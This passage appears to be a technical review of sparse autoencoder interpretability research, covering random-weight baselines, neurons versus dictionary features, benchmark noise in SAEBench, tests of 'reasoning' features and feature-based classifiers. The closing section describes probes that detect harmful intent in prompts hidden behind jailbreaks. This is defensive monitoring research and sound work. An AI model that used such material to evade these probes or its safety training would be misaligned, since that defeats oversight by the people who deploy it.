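Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the resulting activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX documents, and the team could not interpret them. They concluded that training the model gives its activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

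The two results conflict less than they seem to, since both teams found single-token features in random models. Bricken and colleagues looked at what the features responded to, whereas Heap and colleagues used a score on which simple features can do as well as abstract ones. But when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, they found that the spread grew with depth in trained models but not in random ones.

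Model size also matters. In the smallest Pythia models, random versions scored clearly lower than trained ones, which is closer to the one-layer result. Dictionary size may be part of the reason, because each SAE had 64 times as many features as its model had dimensions. The SAEs for Pythia-70M had 32,768 features, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, while those for Pythia-6.9B had 262,144, enough for several per token. But results on Pythia-160M held for dictionaries with 16 to 128 times as many features as the model had dimensions, so dictionary size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

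A good average label score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Evidence from a feature's effects on the model's outputs is stronger. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAE training never uses what the later parts of the model do with a feature, so if a feature's effects fit its label, that agreement must come from the model. They had Claude predict from each label which tokens the feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

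### The return to neurons

Neurons are the obvious alternative to a dictionary. They come with the model, so everyone who downloads it has the same ones, and they don't depend on an SAE seed. The objection was that people could not interpret them. In Anthropic's blind rating of the one-layer model, features had scored far higher than neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that circuits, the sets of units that together produce an output, are as sparse when described with MLP neurons as with SAE features. In the autumn, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme reopened the wider question of how SAE features compare with neurons.

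In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate units and kept only the strongest 50 or so per token. This badly damaged the model's predictions. After they trained one linear correction to the layer's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output more accurately.

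Many transcoder features were copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that both closely matched the neuron's. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary and 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

This may explain part of the seed results. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred across seeds, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 signed neurons in the layer. Of those 22,000, 11,500 were not neuron copies, which contradicts the researchers' claim that only neuron copies recur.

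In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. The simulation is the harder test, because a vague description may be enough to distinguish relevant passages from random ones.

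In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a companion essay from Goodfire, Cammarata goes further and estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, again counting positive and negative values separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

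Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password cracker and about who wrote a Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle, although the inputs seem unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

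### Strong and weak activations

These findings do not necessarily contradict the 2023 result, which held up when later work used similar sampling. Bricken and colleagues sampled evenly across each neuron's range of activation because many neurons look consistent in their strongest examples but respond to a mix of things at weaker activations. Most of the new evidence concerns strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as consistent as transcoder features when they used only the strongest examples, but noticeably less consistent when they sampled across the range.

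The new argument is that weak activations matter little. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence through its highest 3% and lowest 3% of activations, which is a good reason to describe strong activations first. But a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a larger effect on a few unusual texts. An average over ordinary text is also a poor guide to unexpected behaviour in new situations, which the field set out partly to anticipate, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in a LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

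### What a dictionary can still add

Some evidence suggests that dictionaries capture fine distinctions that neurons miss. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-token phrases. The transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the neuron's almost never did. For neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, the figure was 20%. In Gemma 3 4B, translating the Russian word for "red" activated three neurons with mixed meanings, while the transcoder combined two to four neurons into a clean feature for the colour.

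In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that chosen neurons steer models about as well as trained methods but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

Most of this evidence also concerns MLP layers. A transcoder imitates an MLP, and copying the MLP's neurons is an obvious way to do that. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. The neurons of one MLP are not enough to tell what the residual stream represents at a given layer. Even within MLPs, neuron copies were much less common in early layers.

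It is still unclear whether the extra features describe the model's own computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how a transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of response, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron copies alone scored about the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05. The test covers only small changes, and the researchers leave open whether the model represents the phrases that the transcoder found. Training a transcoder on the same network with random weights would help settle this. If it found many of the same phrases, those features would probably reflect the text more than what the model had learned.

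## How much noise there is in benchmark scores

Some gaps between trained SAEs and frozen baselines were small, such as 0.72 against 0.69 for probing with one feature. To interpret such a gap, we need to know how much the score varies when the same test is run again on the same dictionary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this variation for SAEBench, the standard set of tests for new SAE designs.

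Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put together eight metrics and over 200 SAEs to try them on, because better reconstruction did not reliably make dictionaries more useful. Chanin audited five of the eight and one later addition:

- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on the k features most associated with a concept, such as a profession, and reports its accuracy.
- The sae-probes variant does the same with 113 datasets instead of five and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.
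- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut, such as guessing a person's profession from their gender, and measures how much it improves when the N features most associated with the shortcut are off.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the N features that matter most for recognising one class and measures how much more this hurts the classifier for that class than the classifiers for other classes.
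- Automated interpretation, applied here to randomly chosen features, scores how well their labels predict which texts activate them.
- RAVEL is the editing test with Paris and Tokyo, whose "disentanglement" score averages "cause" (changing the target fact) and "isolation" (preserving the others).

SCR is the fraction of the possible improvement in accuracy that the repair achieves. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, the repaired one 70% and a fairly trained one 95%, the score is 10/35, or 0.29. TPP is the target classifier's loss of accuracy minus the other classifiers' loss. If switching off the features lowers the target classifier's accuracy by 12 points and the others' by 3, the score is 0.09. The TPP formula in *SAEBench* has its sign reversed, so a good SAE would get a negative score from code that followed it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*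 (2026) gives a version that counts losses of accuracy as positive, as the published scores do.

The audit is a re-analysis by an insider, although its conclusions are unfavourable to the benchmark. Chanin co-wrote *SAEBench* with 14 others and helped create its absorption metric. The audit leaves out that metric because the metric diagnoses one fault rather than rating overall quality.

### Five runs on one dictionary

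Chanin first ran every test five times with different seeds on one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary never changed, so any variation in the scores came from the tests.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
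| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features off | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features off | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

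The pattern was similar on three other dictionaries, for Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama.

Standard deviations given as a percentage of the score understate the noise in metrics where even a random dictionary scores well above zero. In automated interpretation, ten of the 14 test texts for each feature are random. If none of those activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. Chanin also scored a dictionary with random weights and the same L0 as a real one. The random dictionary scored 0.694 on automated interpretation, and the real one scored 0.790. On sparse probing with five features, the scores were 0.744 and 0.858. A standard deviation of 0.004 in that probing score is 0.5% of the real dictionary's score but 3.5% of the gap between the two dictionaries.

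RAVEL's cause and isolation scores were much noisier than their average. If the two had varied independently, the standard deviation of the average would have been higher, at about 0.013, so runs with a high cause score must have had a low isolation score. RAVEL trains a mask to choose which feature values to transfer, and training apparently produces a different trade-off between the two scores each time.

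### The smallest gap worth believing

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation s√2. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the 95% limit comes from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which puts it at 2.776 standard deviations. The minimum reliable difference is therefore

2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

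For TPP with 50 features off, s is 0.021 and the gap has to be about 0.083. The mean score is 0.094, so a better SAE would have to score about 0.177, nearly twice the mean, for one run of each to show that it was better.

Averaging several runs helps. With three runs per SAE the formula gives 2.27s, and with five it gives 1.46s, or 0.031 for this metric. (Chanin's text puts these multipliers at 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from the formula beside them.)

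These thresholds cover only the noise in the test. Scores also vary when an SAE is retrained with a different seed, so a comparison of two SAE designs has to allow for that too. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports standard deviations over five training seeds for SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For one group of SAEs, the standard deviation was 0.004 on the 113 probing tasks with one feature and 0.009 on RAVEL disentanglement, compared with 0.001 for both in Chanin's repeated tests. If 0.009 is typical, two single RAVEL scores have to differ by about 0.035 to show that one design is better, rather than the 0.004 that test noise alone would require.

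### Published gaps against the threshold

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, proposed a training penalty that makes features closer to perpendicular. They report a 6% improvement on SCR over traditional SAEs, using the same model, layer and dictionary size as the SAE that Chanin tested five times. If 6% means a gain of 0.06, it exceeds the 0.031 threshold for 10 or 20 features turned off but is just below the 0.063 threshold for 50. If it means 6% of the score, the gain is about 0.01 with 10 features off and 0.02 with 50, well below the threshold in both cases.

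A lead at all eight tested sparsity levels would be stronger evidence than a lead in one pair of scores. However, the thresholds come from a different type of SAE and may not apply here. Across Chanin's four dictionaries, the standard deviation of the SCR score with 10 features turned off ranged from 0.005 to 0.009.

Whether a change in TPP exceeds the noise threshold can depend on which dictionary was used to set the threshold. When Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced some training tokens with an ellipsis, TPP on Pythia-160M rose by 0.023 at an L0 of 20. With 10 features turned off, that increase is below the threshold for the Gemma dictionary (0.039) but above the one for the GPT-2 dictionary (0.012). Chanin did not test a Pythia dictionary.

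Test noise cannot explain the largest published gap. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs beat other types by 30% to 40% on measures including SCR, which they measured mainly by switching off 20 features. For Chanin's dictionary, 30% of the SCR score would be 0.079, which is above the threshold of 0.031. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) also reports a clear lead on SCR and TPP, with one Matryoshka SAE at each of five sparsity levels. These results don't show whether a higher SCR score means a better dictionary.

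### Scores that fall as training continues

A sensible metric should improve as an SAE trains. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SCR and TPP, used this as a sanity check and reported that both metrics passed when 50 features were turned off. The first 20 million training tokens accounted for 85% of the final SCR score on average.

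Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs for much longer, on 1.5 billion tokens, and scored them at 28 points during training. After the first 100 million tokens, TPP fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more features turned off, but rose with 10 or fewer turned off. SCR with 10 features turned off fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 and 0.05 over the rest of training, which is more than test noise would explain. Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretation and RAVEL disentanglement all rose.

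The falling scores do not imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, although Chanin writes that they do. The slopes exclude the first 100 million tokens, when the 2024 SAEs made most of their gains, and the random dictionary scored about zero on SCR with 10 features turned off, compared with 0.208 for the real one. The two studies are compatible if the scores rise quickly at first and then fall slowly. In that case, researchers can use the metrics to detect a very bad SAE, but not to judge reliably whether further training helps.

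TPP may not reliably distinguish an intact dictionary from a broken one when few features are turned off. Chanin shuffled a dictionary's decoder directions so that features no longer matched their encoders. SCR fell to about zero, and RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290. TPP with 10 features turned off fell from 0.046 to 0.004, which Chanin counts as a pass. But the intact dictionary's TPP score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so the drop of 0.042 was smaller than the minimum reliable difference of about 0.066.

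Automated interpretation scores can stay nearly flat while the dictionary changes. Ghosh and colleagues scored a ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens at 0.703 and one trained on 500 million at 0.712. The difference of 0.009 is below Chanin's threshold of 0.016. The score for sparse probing with one feature rose more, from 0.756 to 0.805.

### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Researchers usually compare small changes to a design, so Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used, with three seeds per variant. Chanin then split the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuation during training.

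The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. In simulations with pure noise, it accounted for that much in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Four of the seven scores were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the fraction of live features. The other three were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL disentanglement. Even for sae-probes with one feature, the variant explained just 27% of the variation.

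For nine of the 34 scores, each seed produced a different winner. If all the winners had been picked at random, this would have happened for about 13 scores. Chanin treats the result as an illustration, not as separate evidence.

Different metrics also gave almost unrelated rankings of these four SAEs. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.08, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.44 for the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which differed much more from one another.

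These results may mean that the metrics are too noisy to detect real differences, or that the four variants are about equally good. The variants' reconstruction errors did differ consistently, but that need not make their features better or worse. Either way, on most of these tests, a winner chosen from a single run would mostly reflect the random seed.

### Scores against known features

A metric can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin used artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 known true features, some of which occur only together with others. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on these data, each with 4,096 features, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

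The audit compared the scores with two measures of real quality. One is the average cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the true directions after one-to-one matching. The other is how accurately the SAE's features fire when their true counterparts are present. The table gives rank correlations for tests on features common enough for the SAEs to learn.

| Metric | Correlation with correct directions | Correlation with correct firing |
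|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, 10 features off | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 features off | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 features off | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 features off | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing did best overall. It can identify poor dictionaries but hardly separates the good ones. With 16 features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single true features, even though the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin recommends sae-probes but did not build a separate artificial version of it, so this test supports the recommendation only indirectly.

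With 10 features switched off, SCR tracked quality about as well as sparse probing did. But a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because a perfect dictionary represents the shortcut with only one or two features, so switching off 10 also removes information the classifier needs. Switching off 500 would remove even more, which fits the negative correlation in the table.

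Chanin also repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data, and the correlation between SCR and correct directions ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

Chanin advises researchers to avoid both SCR and TPP. The evidence for this advice is strong for TPP and for SCR with many features turned off, but more mixed for SCR with 10 turned off. Both metrics remain in use. In August 2026, three months after the audit, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) marked one method of removing a model's weights as the best on SCR in one layer, with a score of 0.2095 against 0.2008. That gap is smaller than Chanin's threshold for any number of features.

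Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text and a real language model, so Chanin could not check either against known features. Chanin also ran the training experiments only on Gemma-2-2B and did not vary the language model that writes and applies the labels. SAEBench uses GPT-4o-mini for this by default, while Gerasimov and colleagues used Qwen3-32B. They also describe a different mix of test texts, with twelve chosen for their activation and only two chosen at random. A judge that always answered "no" would do badly on that mix, so their label scores are not on the same scale as Chanin's.

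## Whether features detect the concepts they are named for

Benchmarks average over hundreds of features, so a good score is weak evidence about any single one. Researchers who name a feature after a concept are claiming that this particular feature fires when the concept is present and not when it's absent. Other teams have retested such claims for reasoning features and for features used as classifiers, for example to flag dangerous requests.

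### Features for reasoning

Some language models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026, first released in 2025), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues looked for the features behind this behaviour. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1.

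The search started from words. The team compared R1's reasoning traces with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that R1 used unusually often. Words of this kind, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", signal doubt or a change of approach. Each feature then got a score:

score = p · H^0.7 − q

Here p is the feature's share of the SAE's total activation within a few tokens of the ten words, and q is its share everywhere else. H runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the feature responds equally to all ten words. The team took the 200 highest-scoring features, read the texts that activated each one, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

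Steering provided some support. The team added a feature's direction at twice its maximum activation and tested the model on three benchmarks. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the best feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is four more correct answers out of 30. This was the best result from ten features, nine of which the team had picked because they did well on another mathematics test. The same feature shortened the model's reasoning on all three benchmarks, so the gain didn't come from longer reasoning.

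The team also trained SAEs on other combinations of model and text and looked for close matches to the 46 features. An SAE trained on the original Llama model with reasoning traces contained 4% of them, and one trained on the reasoning model with ordinary text contained none. SAEs trained on the reasoning model with reasoning traces contained 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training. If the features only detected words like "perhaps", the original model's SAE should have contained them too, because its training text included the same words. But fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge, and a feature that had only rotated would count as missing.

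Other teams choose reasoning features by contrast. They compare activations on reasoning text with activations on other text, such as direct answers, and keep the features that differ most. Both approaches can pick out features that respond to the way people and models word their reasoning. (Five of the seven authors of the 2025 study later worked on the comparison with random baselines by Korznikov and colleagues.)

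### Ranking the candidates

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It fires reliably on text that contains reasoning and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains typical phrases, such as "therefore".
- It keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

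To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. If activations followed bell curves, a d of 0.2 would mean a random reasoning passage activates the feature more strongly than a random ordinary one 56% of the time, and a d of 0.8 would mean 71%. The top 100 features in each configuration became the candidates. In the main experiments, their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04.

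The study covers 22 configurations, which combine six models, several layers, two collections of reasoning text and three ways of ranking features. In two of them, Ma and colleagues used the same dictionary that Galichin's team had trained, but they ranked its features again and don't report how many of the 46 hand-picked features were among their candidates. Their contrast between reasoning text and general web text is also rather crude, since web text differs from a worked mathematics problem in subject and style as well as in reasoning.

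The ranking alone casts doubt on the candidate features. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on the lists from both collections of reasoning text, one made up of hard mathematics problems and the other of general questions. For the same Gemma model and layer, the two lists of 100 features had only 11 to 32 in common.

### Adding three tokens to ordinary text

To test the second condition, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each candidate most strongly and inserted three of them into ordinary passages. They also tried inserting pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and kept whichever of eight methods had the largest effect. They then recomputed d between the altered and unaltered passages. The table gives the range over the 14 main configurations.

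| Effect of the inserted tokens | d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 10–55% |

The paper's headline figure is that inserted tokens activate 45% to 90% of candidate features, counting the first three rows together. The abstract applies this range to all 22 configurations, but it covers only 14. In the other eight, the share ranged from 43% to 96%. For Galichin's dictionary, the share was 77% with the mathematics problems and 59% with the general questions.

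Chance can't explain these effects, because with 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages, a d of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero. But a small effect is a poor reason to call a feature a word detector, and large effects were much rarer in some models, appearing in only 1% to 8% of candidates in the two Gemma 2 models. The comparison with unaltered passages also doesn't separate the effect of these particular tokens from the effect of inserting any odd words.

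In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, inserting three tokens into ordinary passages closed 94% of the gap in mean feature activation between those passages and reasoning text, but only 36% of the gap in median activation. The means were 417 on ordinary passages, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text, and the medians were 26, 69 and 144. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the mean.

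### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to test the candidate features that inserted tokens did not activate. Given a feature's strongest tokens and example passages, Gemini proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of test case. The first was non-reasoning text that fitted the hypothesis, which counted as a success if it activated the feature to at least half its maximum on the reasoning samples. The second was a paraphrase of reasoning that had activated the feature, which counted as a success if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once it had three successes of each kind.

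Feature 1123 in Gemma 3 4B is a typical case. It fired on a passage that works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. According to Gemini's explanation, the feature responds to first-person accounts full of words like "effectively" and "thoroughly". The feature also fired on an account in that style about stocking a break room with coffee beans, but it barely fired on a plainer version of the sticker problem.

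The team examined 248 features this way in the main configurations, up to 20 per configuration. Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature, and it found none in the other eight configurations either.

A small steering study by Ma and colleagues adds little evidence. They steered Gemma 3 12B with its top three candidate features, at the same relative strength that Galichin's team had used. Accuracy on AIME was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal in their abstract, but two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so steering probably damaged the model's answers in general. The result doesn't contradict the gains Galichin's team found, because the model and features were different.

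### Whether any feature could pass

The definition is arguably too strict. The word "wait" often comes just before a change of plan, so a feature that the model used for backtracking might well fire on it, and the second condition would count that against the feature. Some of Gemini's counterexamples are also debatable. One text that was supposed to contain no reasoning explains what hikers must do to cross a mountain pass, which is arguably a plan. The plainer sticker text reports how to solve the problem instead of working through it, so a feature that detects working through a problem could reasonably not fire on it.

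The search is also so demanding that a feature could be right about nearly all ordinary text and still fail. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts of each kind, guided by the measured activations, and needed only three successes. The paper doesn't report running the same search on a feature with an undisputed meaning, such as Anthropic's feature for Arabic script. Without that comparison, the result of zero out of 248 could mean either that the candidates were bad or that no feature can pass.

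Ma and colleagues call the definition intentionally strict. They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast and accept that a model could spread information about reasoning over many features.

A milder test gave a similar result for ordinary SAEs. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that detect backtracking in Qwen3.5-9B. They fixed each feature's threshold in advance, then tested the feature on passages rewritten without cue words. They did not search for rewrites that would fool a particular feature, but features from two kinds of token-level SAE still detected under 5% of the passages.

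In the same experiment, Wang's team also trained an SAE on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Its backtracking feature did much better, recognising 66% of the rewritten passages. A feature can therefore recognise paraphrased examples of its concept, although this one still missed a third of them and might also fail when tested with Gemini's search. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* similarly argues that single tokens are the wrong unit for studying steps of reasoning.

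Contrast can also go wrong without any cue words. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) examines features that separate good from bad reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B. Three properties of the text, namely its length, a properly closed block and a boxed final answer, were enough to recover most of the separation. The features thus largely tracked whether the model had finished its solution. A simple classifier that counts short word sequences reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out text. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

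Together these results are good evidence that "reasoning" is too broad a label for most features chosen by contrast from token-level SAEs. Some of the descriptions of Galichin's 46 features could still be accurate. They are narrower than "reasoning", and nobody has yet run the full set of tests on them.

### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. They describe the activation for a piece of reasoning as

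h = a·v + b·g

The direction v stands for a cue such as "wait", which is the same every time. The vector g stands for everything that varies between passages with the same kind of reasoning. This vector is random, spreads evenly over n directions perpendicular to v and to each other, and has an average squared length of one. The SAE in this model has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each direction.

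With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the best code shrinks every value by λ/2 and sets values smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps a value of a − λ/2. The varying part has a typical value of only b/√n in each direction, so when n is large almost all of it falls below the cutoff. The expected squared length of what remains is at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

When a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the code keeps 81% of the cue's squared length however large n is. By the exact expression in the proof, it keeps 15% of the varying part when n is 100 and about 1% when n is 400.

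The argument assumes that the varying part has no preferred direction. If a model represented backtracking along one fixed direction, the penalty would affect that direction just as it affects the cue, and an SAE could learn it as easily. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE could lose reasoning that a model represents diffusely, but it is not evidence that real models represent reasoning that way. Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

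### Features as classifiers

If a feature detects a concept, it should help sort texts by whether they contain that concept. The standard tool for this is a linear probe trained on raw activations. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that Anthropic's features could rival such probes at recognising harmful prompts about bioweapons.

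The researchers took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, a step called max-pooling, and trained a classifier on the results. On synthetic prompts, it matched or slightly outperformed a classifier trained on raw activations, but it did worse on their one human dataset. Its clearest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded, for example in base64, where it reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The dictionary used for that result was trained on text with a large extra share of biology. The researchers described the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

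Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested classifiers built from dictionary features on 113 datasets, which Chanin later used to measure benchmark noise. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and public Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods trained on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

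The team simulated someone choosing, from a collection of methods, the one with the best score on validation data. They then measured how the test score changed when the collection also included SAE probes. This avoids comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline, which would favour the SAEs because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly. An extra option can lower the test score because the method that does best on validation data isn't always best on new data.

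The researchers had expected SAEs to help most when a probe might latch on to the wrong pattern, so they made the task harder in four ways:

- With scarce data, the probes had between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- With unbalanced classes, the share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95%.
- With noisy labels, up to half of the training labels were wrong.
- With shifted data, the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language.

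On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions. Under the last condition, they often generalised worse than logistic regression, the opposite of Anthropic's result on translated prompts. Possible reasons for the difference include the extra biology text used to train Anthropic's dictionary and the way each team combined tokens.

### An advantage that shrank

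Kantamneni and colleagues first compared probes using only the last token of each text, whereas Anthropic had pooled over the whole prompt. They therefore added max-pooling, and SAE probes then won much more often.

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets on which the SAE won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention-pooled | 8.7% |

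The second row is an unfair comparison, because only the SAE probe sees the whole text. Anthropic had max-pooled the raw activations too, but that is a weak baseline. A single coordinate of the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum over a prompt isn't very informative. For the third row, Kantamneni's team trained a probe that can choose where to look:

output = w₁(x₁·v) + w₂(x₂·v) + …

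Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is the probe's direction, and the weights wₜ sum to one. A second trained vector q sets these weights, so that tokens with a larger xₜ·q count for more. More than half of the SAE's wins disappeared against this baseline.

The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper reports using 60 for this comparison. The change from the second row to the third therefore involves only about five datasets. The comparison also can't show what happened in Anthropic's experiment, because the bioweapons data are not public. But in a post about lessons from the work, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs elsewhere in the project also repeatedly vanished once they had found a strong baseline. Their conclusions were substantially more negative than in a post they had published a few months earlier.

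### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on one practically important task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that hid it behind a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones that only asked the model to count the words in a harmful request. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and disguises and tested them on new ones.

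A linear probe on the raw activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

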